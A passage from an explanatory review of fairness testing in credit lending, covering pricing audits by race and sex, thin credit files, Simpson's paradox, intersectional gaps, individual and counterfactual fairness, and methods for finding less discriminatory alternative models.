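| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

Higher interest rates do not by themselves show that the platform overcharged black borrowers. They paid 0.8 percentage points more than white borrowers, but this was a good price relative to their risk. The extra interest did not make up for their higher default rate, and the platform earned less from them than from any other racial group in the table. Men and women paid almost the same rate, but women defaulted less often, so women paid more relative to their risk and the platform earned more from them.

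The researchers considered several other explanations:

- **The platform may have wanted higher returns from riskier borrowers.** It did, and its own targets were among the highest for black borrowers and men. If it had priced their loans accurately, it should have earned slightly more from them.
- **Black borrowers and men may have been better at shopping around.** If they accepted only the best offers, the platform would earn less from them even if its offers were fair. The researchers estimated what it would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for, and found much the same gaps.
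- **The platform may have charged some people more because they were willing to pay more.** The researchers treat this as a form of discrimination that the test ought to detect, because US courts have refused to accept "market forces" as a justification for unequal loan terms.

### The error in the platform's model

The researchers think the main cause was that the platform's model misjudged risk for some groups. The platform would not share its risk scores, so they built their own model from the same variables, without race or sex. Its predictions were accurate on average for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it clearly underestimated how often black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. At the same interest rate, black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men, which suggests that the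 platform's own model made the same mistakes.

The cause of these errors is unclear. One possibility is that people with the same finances on paper differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money is short, and no lender records this help.

When the researchers added estimated race and sex to their model, its predictions matched actual default rates for every group. They calculated that if a lender used this model, approval rates would fall by about 3 percentage points for black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and rise by about 1 point for applicants from the other racial groups and 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. Using such a model would be unlawful because it would be disparate treatment.

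If a lender in this position ignores sex, it charges women more than their risk justifies, which the researchers say could be disparate impact under federal law. But taking sex into account breaks the law more directly. The researchers note that a lender could look for other variables that would remove the error, but nobody knows what those variables are or whether lenders could collect them.

The results cover only prices, so a lender could refuse half of its black applicants at random and still pass the test if it charged the other half fair prices. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they relied on estimates of race, which may have made the gaps look smaller than they were. They studied one lender and one kind of loan. They expect similar errors elsewhere, because other studies have found that credit scores underestimate risk for black borrowers, but the size and direction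 may differ. Three-year loans made in 2019 were still running when the pandemic began, so the repayment patterns may not be typical.

### Thin credit files

A lender can also approve two equally reliable groups at different rates because it knows less about one of them. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 applicants, half have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 50% chance. Group A's credit files are detailed enough for the lender to tell the two halves apart. Group B's files contain almost nothing, so the lender gives everyone in the group the average, 70%. With a cutoff of 80%, it approves 50 people in Group A and nobody in Group B, even though its scores are calibrated for both groups. With a cutoff of 65%, it still approves 50 people in Group A but all 100 in Group B, so thin files can raise a group's approval rate as well as lower it.

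Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that files of this kind matter in the US mortgage market. They linked the credit records of 50 million people to data on their income, homes and loans, then checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. For refused applicants, they looked at whether the person fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as a credit card or car loan.

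The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. A score with an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a perfect score has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

Blattner and Nelson built a separate model for each group, using 219 variables on 364,979 applicants. This should have helped if the scoring formula suited some groups badly. They also tried giving minority applicants more weight in a single model. Neither method made much difference. About half of the accuracy gap between minority and other applicants came from what their credit files contained. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about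 twice as likely as others to have only one or two.

Knowing someone's group can correct the average estimate for that group, but it helps little in predicting which of its members will repay. This is consistent with the audit of the fintech platform, where adding race and sex to the model raised its AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667.

Blattner and Nelson then simulated mortgage lending decisions with scores that were equally precise for everybody. The gaps in approval rates shrank by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people whom lenders had mistakenly refused, given their true risk. These figures depend on a simplified model of lending that leaves out prices, and the researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses. Still, they suggest that a lender could have a large approval gap because of missing information, without any prejudice or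 real difference in risk behind that part of the gap.

### Credit scores and repayment by race

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) tested the same family of credit scores on a larger scale. They linked the credit records of more than 25 million people to census and tax data, so they did not have to estimate race from names. In 2020 the average VantageScore was 719 for white people, 621 for black people, 670 for Hispanic people and 746 for Asian people.

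The first test was of calibration. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. By this test, black people's scores were too high. Adjusting the scores for this difference would widen the gap between the average scores of black and white people in this age group from 100 points to about 130.

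But among people who did not fall behind on any debt in those four years, black people's scores were about 70 points lower than white people's. Even among people with no late payments on record between 1997 and 2020, black people's scores were about 13 points lower. The scores were therefore too harsh on black people by this test, although they were too lenient by the earlier one.

These results are weak evidence about any particular lender's model. People who miss a credit card payment may still keep up with their mortgage, and lenders can use information that is not in a credit score. This may be why Blattner and Nelson found no such calibration error among people who only just qualified for a mortgage. Bakker and colleagues found almost identical scores for men and women and no meaningful differences by sex in the rest of their analysis. The evidence that lenders overestimate women's risk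 is therefore weaker than the evidence that they underestimate black borrowers' risk.

By age 25, more than 69% of black people had a payment at least 90 days late on their record, compared with 31% of white people. Differences in income over more than a decade explained only 30% of the racial gap in repayment. By studying families that moved, Bakker and colleagues estimated that the effect of growing up in a place accounts for around half of the differences in late payment between people from different hometowns.

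### When the measure of risk reflects past exclusion

So far, a gap has counted as discrimination only if differences in risk cannot explain it. Some scholars think this standard excuses lenders too easily, because past injustice may have caused the differences in risk.

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that accurate data reflect. If biased managers give women poor reviews, the reviews are inaccurate, and better data would help. If employers discriminate against black workers and pay them less, the workers' low incomes are a fact, and Hellman argues that more accurate data will not remove the unfairness of acting on those incomes. A lender that refuses someone because of a low income caused by discrimination makes the original injustice worse. Hellman calls this compounding injustice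 and argues that it is a moral reason against the refusal, though other reasons can outweigh it.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a perfect predictor would always satisfy it. Equalised odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration all have this property, as do 13 of the 20 metrics in a review they examined. A lender with perfect foresight would satisfy these metrics without having to ask why base rates differ between groups. The same lender would fail statistical parity when base rates differ, which would prompt that question. They call statistical parity "bias transforming" because a lender using it has to decide which differences between groups it is willing to accept.

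In "Bias Preservation in Machine Learning", Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that bias-preserving metrics fit poorly with European discrimination law, which aims to reduce inequality as well as prevent new discrimination. A lender that chose such a metric might have to justify the inequality the metric leaves in place.

This argument is stronger for hiring than for lending, because a hiring model often learns from past managers' decisions, which may have been prejudiced, while a credit model learns from whether people repaid. Repayment records can be biased too, but if they are accurate, ignoring them can hurt the people the metric is meant to help. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that forcing equal approval rates could lead to loans that people cannot repay and to more bankruptcies in disadvantaged groups.

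### Both positions on one loan

Hellman gives the example of Darnell, who earns less than he should because employers discriminate against black job applicants. Darnell applies for a loan. Suppose the lender gains $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $1,500 on a default, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 60%. The lender estimates that Darnell has a 55% chance of repaying. With the salary he would have had without discrimination, the estimate would be 65%.

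On the view that only unexplained gaps are discrimination, the lender has done nothing wrong. It would refuse a white applicant with the same income and credit history, and the estimate for Darnell is accurate. The lender would pass any of the tests above if they were done properly.

Hellman thinks the refusal still needs a justification, because discrimination against Darnell at work is now also keeping him from getting a loan. Approving him would cost the lender $125 on average (0.55 × $1,000 − 0.45 × $1,500 = −$125), a small amount to pay to avoid that harm. For someone with a 30% chance of repaying, the expected loss would be $750 and the borrower would probably default, so the lender would have a much stronger case for refusing. Hellman accepts that the lender has good reasons to refuse and that her principle may change the result only for people close to the cutoff.

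The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the statistical tests show whether the lender treats people with the same risk alike, while Hellman's argument concerns what the lender owes to people whose risk is higher because someone wronged them. A lender can't see which applicants have low incomes because of discrimination, but Hellman thinks it is enough that discrimination is the likely cause. The lender would still have to lower the cutoff for everybody, since lowering it only for black applicants would be disparate treatment.

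Adding rent records to the model would be justified on both views. Suppose Darnell has always paid his rent on time, and the records raise his estimated chance of repaying to 70%. The lender would then expect to make $250 on his loan. The new model might also be the less discriminatory alternative that could defeat the lender's defence in a disparate impact case, even if the old model's gap was entirely due to differences in measured risk. Rent records would not help everyone in Darnell's position, because discrimination can also make it harder to pay rent on time.

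If Darnell's rent record were poor as well, only a lender willing to lose money would approve him, and its competitors might not follow. Hellman discusses the same problem for life insurers, which have a financial reason to charge victims of domestic abuse more because they are more likely to die. If only one insurer stopped doing this, it could lose customers to cheaper rivals, so she suggests the law may have to forbid the practice for all insurers, as many US states have done.

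## When equal group averages hide unfair treatment

A lender with equal group averages may still discriminate against some applicants, because an average does not show which people got the loans. A gap between two groups can also exist without discrimination.

### Approving the wrong people

Suppose the lender in the worked example wants to match Group A's approval rate of 90%, so it needs 900 approvals in Group B. It approves all 700 people in the middle and bottom bands and only 200 of the 300 in the top band. Statistical parity holds exactly and the AIR is 1, but the lender has refused 100 of the safest applicants in Group B while approving all 300 of the riskiest.

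If the lender had refused 100 people from the bottom band instead, 570 of its 900 borrowers in Group B would have repaid. As it is, 510 repay and 390 default. US courts have held that an equal total does not excuse this kind of treatment.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) raised this objection to statistical parity in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They describe an organisation that chooses unqualified members of a protected group so that it can later use their poor results to justify rejecting the group. They also mention a report that some firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones. In the lending example, the lender's records would show a default rate of 43% in Group B and 17% in Group A, which a manager could cite as a reason to lend less to Group B.

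The same thing can happen by accident. Dwork and colleagues imagine an organisation that looks for talent in the wrong places because it does not know which careers the most able members of a group tend to choose.

Some other group metrics would detect the swap. Predictive parity clearly fails, because only 57% of Group B's borrowers repay, against 83% of Group A's. Equal opportunity would miss the swap, because the lender approves 510 of Group B's 600 repayers under both the original rule and the new one. The most direct check is to compare approvals within each band. In the top band, the lender approves everyone in Group A and 67% of Group B, and in the bottom band it approves nobody in Group A and everyone in Group B.

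### Combinations of characteristics

Lenders usually test for fairness by race and by sex separately. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that approves only black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the model approves half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women. The paper calls this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

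A less extreme case could easily pass a real audit. Here 200 people apply from each combination:

| | White | Black | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 140 approved (70%) | 150 approved (75%) | 72.5% |
| Women | 150 approved (75%) | 100 approved (50%) | 62.5% |
| Both sexes | 72.5% | 62.5% | 67.5% |

The adverse impact ratio is 0.86 for both race and sex, so a lender using the four-fifths rule would pass both tests. But Black women's approval rate is 0.71 times that of white men.

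The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw identified the same problem in employment law in 1989. Black women often lost discrimination cases because courts compared them with black men or white women, and neither group faced the same treatment.

Kim and colleagues looked for this pattern in 129,457 loans of up to €700 that an online lender made in Spain between 2013 and 2019. They trained a model to predict repayment without giving it the five characteristics they planned to test: gender, age, marital status, single parenthood and number of children. For each comparison, they averaged two gaps in approval rates, one among repayers and one among defaulters, and counted an average within 10 percentage points of zero as fair.

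Every comparison on a single characteristic passed. When the researchers combined two characteristics, six comparisons failed. A negative number means the model approved the first group less often.

| Comparison | All borrowers | Within a subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 against older | +0.6 | −15.1 among married people |
| Under 25 against older | +0.6 | −12.1 among people with one or two children |
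| One or two children against none | −0.4 | −14.0 among under-25s |
| Three or more children against none | −3.1 | −14.4 among under-25s |
| Three or more children against none | −3.1 | −12.3 among single people |
| Single parents against others | −2.6 | −12.1 among under-25s |

The overall gap for age was close to zero because the model slightly favoured young people who were single or had no children, which offset its less favourable treatment of young parents and young married people.

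These results do not prove that the model was unfair to young parents. Only 52% of young borrowers with one or two children repaid, compared with 65% of all borrowers, and even an accurate score has unequal error rates when groups repay at different rates. The data also cover only people who received a loan. But a lender that tested age alone would not have known to investigate.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments published in 2019 in which common methods for making models fairer often equalised results on each characteristic but left large gaps between groups defined by combinations of characteristics.

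Testing every combination is difficult, partly because the groups become small. With 20 applicants in each cell of the table above instead of 200, the 95% range for the ratio between black women and white men would run from 0.42 to 1.21, so the lender could not tell whether there was a problem. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) audited an ordinary model on the small German Credit data set. Each test covered about 31 subgroups and found an average of 0.3 statistically significant violations. Because the subgroups were so small, this is weak evidence that the model was fair.

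The number of groups also grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group can be as hard as finding the rule that best fits noisy data, a problem that no known algorithm always solves quickly. In practice, ordinary machine learning often finds good answers to that problem, so an auditor can train a model to predict the lender's decisions from protected characteristics alone and then examine the groups that the model identifies. Kearns and colleagues used this approach on data about communities and crime, with groups defined by 18 characteristics.

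An auditor cannot require equal results for every conceivable group because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of group matter.

### Combining products, regions or months

A lender that reports one figure for its whole business can hide gaps in every part of it, for example in both its car loans, which are fairly easy to get, and its unsecured personal loans, which are harder to get.

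| | Group A: applicants | Group A: approved | Group B: applicants | Group B: approved | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 200 | 180 (90%) | 800 | 560 (70%) | 0.78 |
| Personal loans | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 60 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both | 1,000 | 580 (58%) | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 1.07 |

Group B does much worse on both products but slightly better overall, because most of its members apply for the loan that is easier to get. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can also occur when a lender combines results from different regions, if Group B's applicants live mostly in regions where the lender approves most applicants.

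Combining months can hide unequal approval rates even when the mix of applicants stays the same. For example, a lender might approve 50% of Group A all year, but 35% of Group B from January to June and 65% from July to December. If each group applies evenly through the year, both annual rates will be 50%, but the higher rate after June does not help the Group B applicants refused earlier.

Separate figures for each product can also mislead, because the lender may have influenced who applied for which one. If its website directs Group B to an expensive product and Group A to a cheap one, approval rates may be equal within each product even though Group B gets worse loans. The lender therefore needs to check how applicants reached each product as well as their outcomes there.

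*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) audits a model that divides applicants in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda into three segments. The audit calculates approval ratios overall and for each segment. It also measures how often the model sends members of each group to the segment where an opaque machine learning model drives the decision. The paper warns against treating the figure for one segment as proof of fairness within it.

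### Stages that approval tests miss

Hurlin and colleagues note that a lender can also discriminate by demanding more guarantees, or in how it handles requests to refinance a loan or raise a credit limit. A test of approvals on new applications would miss this, just as it misses unequal prices.

Unequal marketing is especially easy to miss because people who never see an offer do not appear in the lender's application data. Suppose each group has 1,000 creditworthy people, and an advertisement reaches 600 of them in Group A and 200 in Group B. If half of those who see it apply and the lender approves 80% of each group's applicants, Group A gets 240 loans and Group B gets 80. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is still 1 because it compares only the approval rates, which are equal.

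Dwork and colleagues cite a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* article about a tracking network that sorted visitors to a website into 66 categories, using information such as browsing history and shopping habits. The card issuer Capital One used the categories to decide which credit cards to show people. Dwork and colleagues are concerned about steering, the illegal practice of guiding minority customers towards worse credit. They also point out that a lender could drive a group away by showing it an unpleasant advertisement, without refusing any applicants.

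Among approved borrowers, the platform in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* charged women more than their risk justified, which approval rates would not have shown. A low credit limit can have lasting effects because a customer who uses more of her available credit will usually have a lower credit score. If she owes $3,000 on a card, she uses 38% of an $8,000 limit but 75% of a $4,000 limit. Treating late payers unequally, for example by sending only one group's accounts to a debt collector, can distort repayment records and also harms the borrowers.

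Lenders examine some of these stages more closely than others. People at several firms told Black and colleagues that they rate each model by its fair lending risk. Models that approve or price loans usually get a full disparate impact review, while models that seem further removed from the customer get a lighter one. This is a reasonable way to divide limited staff time, but a model that chooses who receives an offer may deserve closer review, even though it is further from the final decision.

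### Proxies whose effects cancel out

A model can also penalise a protected group through one variable and favour it through another. Suppose a model deducts 50 points from anyone who has taken a career break, which applies to 40% of women and 10% of men. This lowers women's average score by 15 points relative to men's. If the model also adds 30 points for having a department store card, which 60% of women and 10% of men have, women's average rises by 15 points relative to men's, and the two effects cancel out.

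The average scores are then equal, so the SMD is zero. But a woman who has taken a career break and has no store card still loses 50 points, and the bonus that other women receive does not help her. If having a card is unrelated to taking a break, 16% of women are in this position. The deduction might be justified if career breaks predict default among both men and women, but the equal averages provide no evidence either way.

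Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, tried to measure how often a model reaches the same decision for similar people in different groups but for different reasons. They matched each applicant with a real person from the other group who had the same repayment outcome and similar financial features. They then divided the model's score for each person among its inputs and compared the results within each pair.

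On the German Credit data, three standard methods for equalising outcomes put about 90% of applicants in the category "same decision, different reasons", compared with 68% for a model with no fairness correction and 17% for one the researchers trained to give consistent reasons. They argue that such differences in reasons are disparate treatment even when approval rates are balanced.

That conclusion is too strong. A formula that ignores group membership will give different reasons to two people whose records differ, and the researchers do not list savings or past repayment among the features they matched on in the German data. Some of their matched pairs probably differed in ways a lender may legitimately consider. The method is more useful for finding variables to investigate than for proving discrimination.

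### Individual fairness

Some researchers think that a fairness test should protect each applicant, and not only the average member of a group. Dwork and colleagues propose individual fairness, the principle that a lender should treat similar people similarly. To make this precise, they start with a distance between any two people, d(x, y), which is 0 if they are alike for the purpose of the decision and larger if they are not. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition is

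|P(approve x) − P(approve y)| ≤ d(x, y)

The lender's approval probabilities for two people can therefore differ by no more than the distance between them. To test a credit model, an auditor would choose how to measure distance, find pairs of applicants who are close together, and check whether the model treats them alike.

If the distance between two people is the difference between their chances of repaying, the lender that swapped applicants in Group B fails the test, because it approves everyone in Group A's top band but only two-thirds of the equally reliable people in Group B's top band.

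The lender's original rule also fails. It approves all of the middle band and none of the bottom band, though the two are only 0.3 apart. Any strict cutoff has this problem, because it approves people just above it and rejects people just below it. One rule that passes approves the whole top band and uses a lottery to approve 70% of the middle band and 40% of the bottom band. The lender would then make many loans it expects to lose money on.

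Individual fairness does not guarantee equal approval rates either. Under the lottery, the lender approves 88% of Group A and 70% of Group B. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap individual fairness allows equals the smallest average change in people's positions needed to make the two groups' distributions match. Here that is 18 percentage points, so the lottery produces the largest gap allowed.

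Whether a rule passes depends on who decides which people are similar. If the auditor had set the distance between neighbouring bands at 1, the original rule would have passed. A lender that measures distance with its own credit score may miss that score's errors, since two people equally likely to repay may have different scores if one has little credit history. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the distance is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could set it, and that it should be public and open to revision.

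*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning the distance between applicants from people's answers to questions such as "Is this applicant more similar to the second person or the third?" The method provably recovers the distance behind the answers if they follow a standard statistical model. Someone still has to choose who answers, and loan officers and rejected applicants might answer differently.

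The idea that similar applicants should be treated alike is close to how many people talk about discrimination. Kumar and colleagues compare it to the legal phrase "similarly situated" and to the CFPB's conditional marginal effect, which depends on the same kind of judgement about who is comparable. European regulators have also been concerned with individuals, and a Finnish tribunal has ruled against a lender for judging a person by group statistics.

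### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Changing the race on an application and rerunning the model is a weaker test, because a model that does not use race would always pass it. The paper's definition also accounts for how belonging to a different group might have changed the person's schooling, job or neighbourhood.

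The test therefore needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each characteristic affects the others. The auditor uses a person's record to infer the background factors that group membership did not cause. The auditor then changes the person's group in the model, recalculates everything that depends on it, and compares the new decision with the original.

Suppose each person's income is $50,000 plus or minus a personal amount, and employer discrimination lowers each Group B member's income by $5,000. An applicant in Group B who earns $42,000 has a personal amount of −$3,000, so she would earn $47,000 in Group A. If the lender requires $45,000, it refuses her but would have approved her in Group A, so it fails the test.

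Suppose instead that Group B's incomes are lower because many of its members live in a low-wage region, and that the auditor does not treat living there as an effect of group membership. Changing the applicant's group then leaves her income at $42,000, so the lender passes. Both explanations can fit the same data. Kusner and colleagues say that the equations behind such explanations generally cannot be disproved, even with experiments, and should be treated as provisional conjectures.

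A lender could reduce its dependence on these equations by using only characteristics that group membership does not affect, but there are few of those. Kusner and colleagues also suggest inferring hidden background factors or using the part of each characteristic that group membership does not explain. When they tried both methods on data from 21,790 law students to predict first-year grades, the typical error was 3% to 4% larger than for a model that left out race and sex.

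The method can also conflict with US law. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that knows aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and that members of one race prefer red cars for unrelated reasons. If the insurer uses car colour and ignores race, it overcharges members of that race. In a simple version of the example, adding race to the formula removes the overcharge, but a US lender's use of race in this way would be disparate treatment.

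If nothing in the model causes a person's group, as is usually assumed, a decision based only on factors that group does not affect will also satisfy statistical parity. Lucas Rosenblatt and Teal Witter argued in 2023 that counterfactual fairness and statistical parity are basically the same. Ricardo Silva, who helped develop counterfactual fairness, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). The swapped applicants show why parity alone is not enough. If being in Group B never improves a person's band, the 100 people the lender refused from that group's top band would all have been approved in Group A.

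Causal methods can also divide a gap into parts. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, analysed 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State from 2022. Lenders refused black applicants 7.9 percentage points more often than others. He attributes about 77% of this gap to financial characteristics such as debt and income, and calls the other 23% a lower bound on direct discrimination. But the 23% may include the effects of factors that lenders saw and the data omit, as in an ordinary regression.

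Rajamanickam cites a review of 414 articles that found no study applying counterfactual fairness to real credit data, partly because the causal model is hard to specify. Newer methods need a less detailed model. *FairPFN* (2025) describes a framework that sorts variables into a few broad roles and measures direct, indirect and spurious effects of group membership.

Kumar and colleagues doubt that any of this will transfer easily to compliance work. Besides the practical problems, they cite the objection that race is not a separate characteristic that can be changed while the rest of a person stays the same. On this view, what a causal model treats as effects of race, such as where someone lives, are partly what it means to belong to a racial group in a segregated society.

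## From a measured gap to a changed model

US lenders test their credit models mainly with group metrics such as the AIR and the SMD. Black and colleagues asked 35 interviewees what happens when one of these tests reveals a gap. All interviewees at lenders covered by fair lending law described a dedicated team for this work, but the teams' methods and influence varied widely. The researchers interviewed nobody from a smaller lender or a state regulator, and interviewees may have described their employers' programmes too favourably. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

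### Testing a new model

Staff first rule out protected characteristics as inputs to a new model and ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. Then they check statistically whether any variable is closely correlated with a protected characteristic. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders often keep colour-coded lists in which red variables are prohibited, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

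Reviewing variables one at a time can miss a harmful combination, like the one that apparently acted as a proxy for gender in the German Credit experiment by Hurlin and colleagues. Lenders therefore also test the results of the models they rate as riskiest, checking whether gaps between groups are statistically and practically significant. Each lender sets its own threshold for concern because regulators have not set one.

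One lawyer's firm compares the default rate its model predicts for each group with that group's past default rate. If the model does not widen the gap between groups, the firm treats it as low-risk. This is close to a calibration check, and the lender in the worked example would pass it because its average score for each group equals the group's base rate. The lender would pass even if another model could approve more of Group B's repayers. A lawyer at another firm said the firm often skips statistical testing for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because it isn't sure what it would change in response to the results.

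### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

If a model fails the test, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that one almost always exists, because many different models can predict repayment equally well. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

To illustrate it, they imagine a model that makes one mistake among ten people. There are ten such models, each wrong about a different person, and all are 90% accurate. Now suppose five of the ten people belong to Group A and five to Group B, four in each group would repay, and the mistake is refusing a repayer. If that person is in Group B, the lender approves 80% of Group A and 60% of Group B, an AIR of 0.75. If the person is in Group A, the AIR is 1.33.

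With thousands of applicants, different models can distribute the same number of mistakes in far more ways. Which model a lender gets depends partly on chance, such as the order in which the software reads the data, so a developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find the one with the smallest gap.

The counting argument shows that better sets of decisions exist, but the lender also needs a formula that produces them for new applicants. Almost any model is easy to improve with hindsight. In the worked example, someone who knew the outcomes could approve the 90 people in Group B's bottom band who would repay, which would increase the lender's profit and raise the AIR from 0.78 to 0.88. But no lender could have identified those 90 people when they applied.

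Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, conclude that no purely quantitative definition of the term will work and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on searching for such an algorithm, but offer evidence that these limits are weak in a formal sense.

Researchers define a less discriminatory alternative in different ways. Black, Koepke and colleagues compare groups' approval rates. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups and to divide errors more fairly between them. It also provides a statistical test of whether such an algorithm exists.

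The choice of fairness definition can decide whether a new model counts as a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose that adding rent records changes the lender's decisions only in Group B. Using them, the lender approves 100 people in the bottom band, 60 of whom would repay, and rejects 100 in the middle band, only 30 of whom would. It now approves 540 of Group B's repayers instead of 510, and 160 defaulters instead of 190. The gap in equal opportunity falls from 11 points to 6. But the lender still approves 700 people in Group B, so the adverse impact ratio is still 0.78, and the new model is no improvement by the approval-rate definition.

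### How lenders search for an alternative

Most of the interviewees who discussed searching said their firms mainly use drop-one analysis. The lender removes one variable, retrains the model, measures its performance and the gap, puts the variable back and repeats this with the next one. For a model with 20 variables, this produces 20 alternatives out of about a million possible combinations.

Drop-one analysis suits a simple scorecard, where each variable adds or subtracts points. In a model with hundreds of overlapping variables, the others can usually make up for a missing one, so dropping it barely changes the predictions or the gap. Several interviewees said the method no longer works for complex models, but a former regulator said companies generally do no more than drop or change variables.

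A few firms build thousands of candidate models with different inputs and training settings, then choose the one with the smallest gap among those within 1% to 2% of the best performance. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* calls a search within one type of model "vertical" and proposes adding a "horizontal" search across types, using mortgage lending as its case study.

Another approach, adversarial debiasing, reduces the gap during training. The developer trains a second model to guess each applicant's group from the first model's scores, and penalises the first model when the guesses are good. The first model then learns to predict repayment while revealing less about the group. The online lender Upstart says it uses this method, but its page *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* is promotional and is weak evidence of how well the method works. An engineer in the interview study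 said a related method had been far more effective than drop-one analysis.

Reducing the gap for one group can widen it for another. One engineer said they had to check results across a two-by-seven grid of demographic groups, and that reducing every gap at once can be very hard.

Critics in the industry object that a lender could go on searching forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for when to stop retraining. It estimates the most that one more model could be expected to gain, which is the chance that the model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the likely improvement if it does. After t models, with 95% confidence, that chance is at most

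1 − [(t − 1) / 0.05 + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

After 61 models, the expected gain from one more is at most about 11% of the largest possible gain. If the best model so far has a gap of 5 points, the next one can improve on it by 5 points at most, so its expected gain is no more than 0.56 points. A lender that considers a gain of 0.1 points too small to justify the cost of another model could stop after about 450 models.

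The rule is cautious because it assumes that any better model might eliminate the gap entirely. In experiments on three public data sets, including one of mortgage applications, the gains shrank much sooner. After about 60 models, each additional one added only hundredths of a percent. The guarantee covers only rerunning the same training process, so a lender that stops early may still find a better model by collecting different data or changing the variables.

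### What a search can find

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, treat the search as an optimisation problem. They look for the model with the smallest gap between groups that neither refuses a larger share of would-be repayers than the lender does now nor approves a larger share of would-be defaulters. Many fairness methods approximate these error rates to make them easier to compute, but Gillis and colleagues count the errors exactly, using software that can sometimes prove that no better model exists. The proof covers only linear models, which add up weighted inputs, built from the variables supplied.

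They ran 18 audits, using three data sets, two types of original model, and three scenarios, such as a lender that had tightened its standards. Each audit used 60% of the data to build the original model, 20% to search for an alternative, and 20% for a final test. They tried to reduce the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between groups in the share of would-be repayers refused.

In all 18 audits, the search found a model with a smaller gap than the original, and in 15 of them the gap was still smaller in the final test. The table shows two of the audits, both with an ordinary logistic regression as the original model. Each cell gives the figure for the original model first, then the figure for the alternative.

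| Data | Gap between groups | Would-be repayers refused | Would-be defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, search data | 13.9% → 3.3% | 52.3% → 50.9% | 9.6% → 8.6% |
| FICO, final test | 10.2% → 2.3% | 51.2% → 52.1% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German Credit, search data | 12.3% → 0.0% | 36.2% → 0.0% | 30.5% → 28.8% |
| German Credit, final test | 6.9% → 4.7% | 42.4% → 20.9% | 34.4% → 62.3% |

In the final FICO test, the alternative removed more than three-quarters of the gap, while each error rate rose by only about one point. The audit compared people with and without thin credit files. Having a thin file is not a legally protected characteristic, but lenders use the category in internal audits because it is related to characteristics that are.

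The German Credit result is much less useful, even though it counts among the 15 successes. On the search data, the alternative approved every would-be repayer. In the final test, it approved 62% of would-be defaulters, while the original model approved 34%. No lender would accept that as comparable performance. The search used 56 variables on only about 200 people, so the model could fit those people almost perfectly without generalizing well to others.

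Gillis and colleagues say that a lender should treat an alternative found this way as a reason to rework its model, not as a ready replacement.

### How much performance to give up

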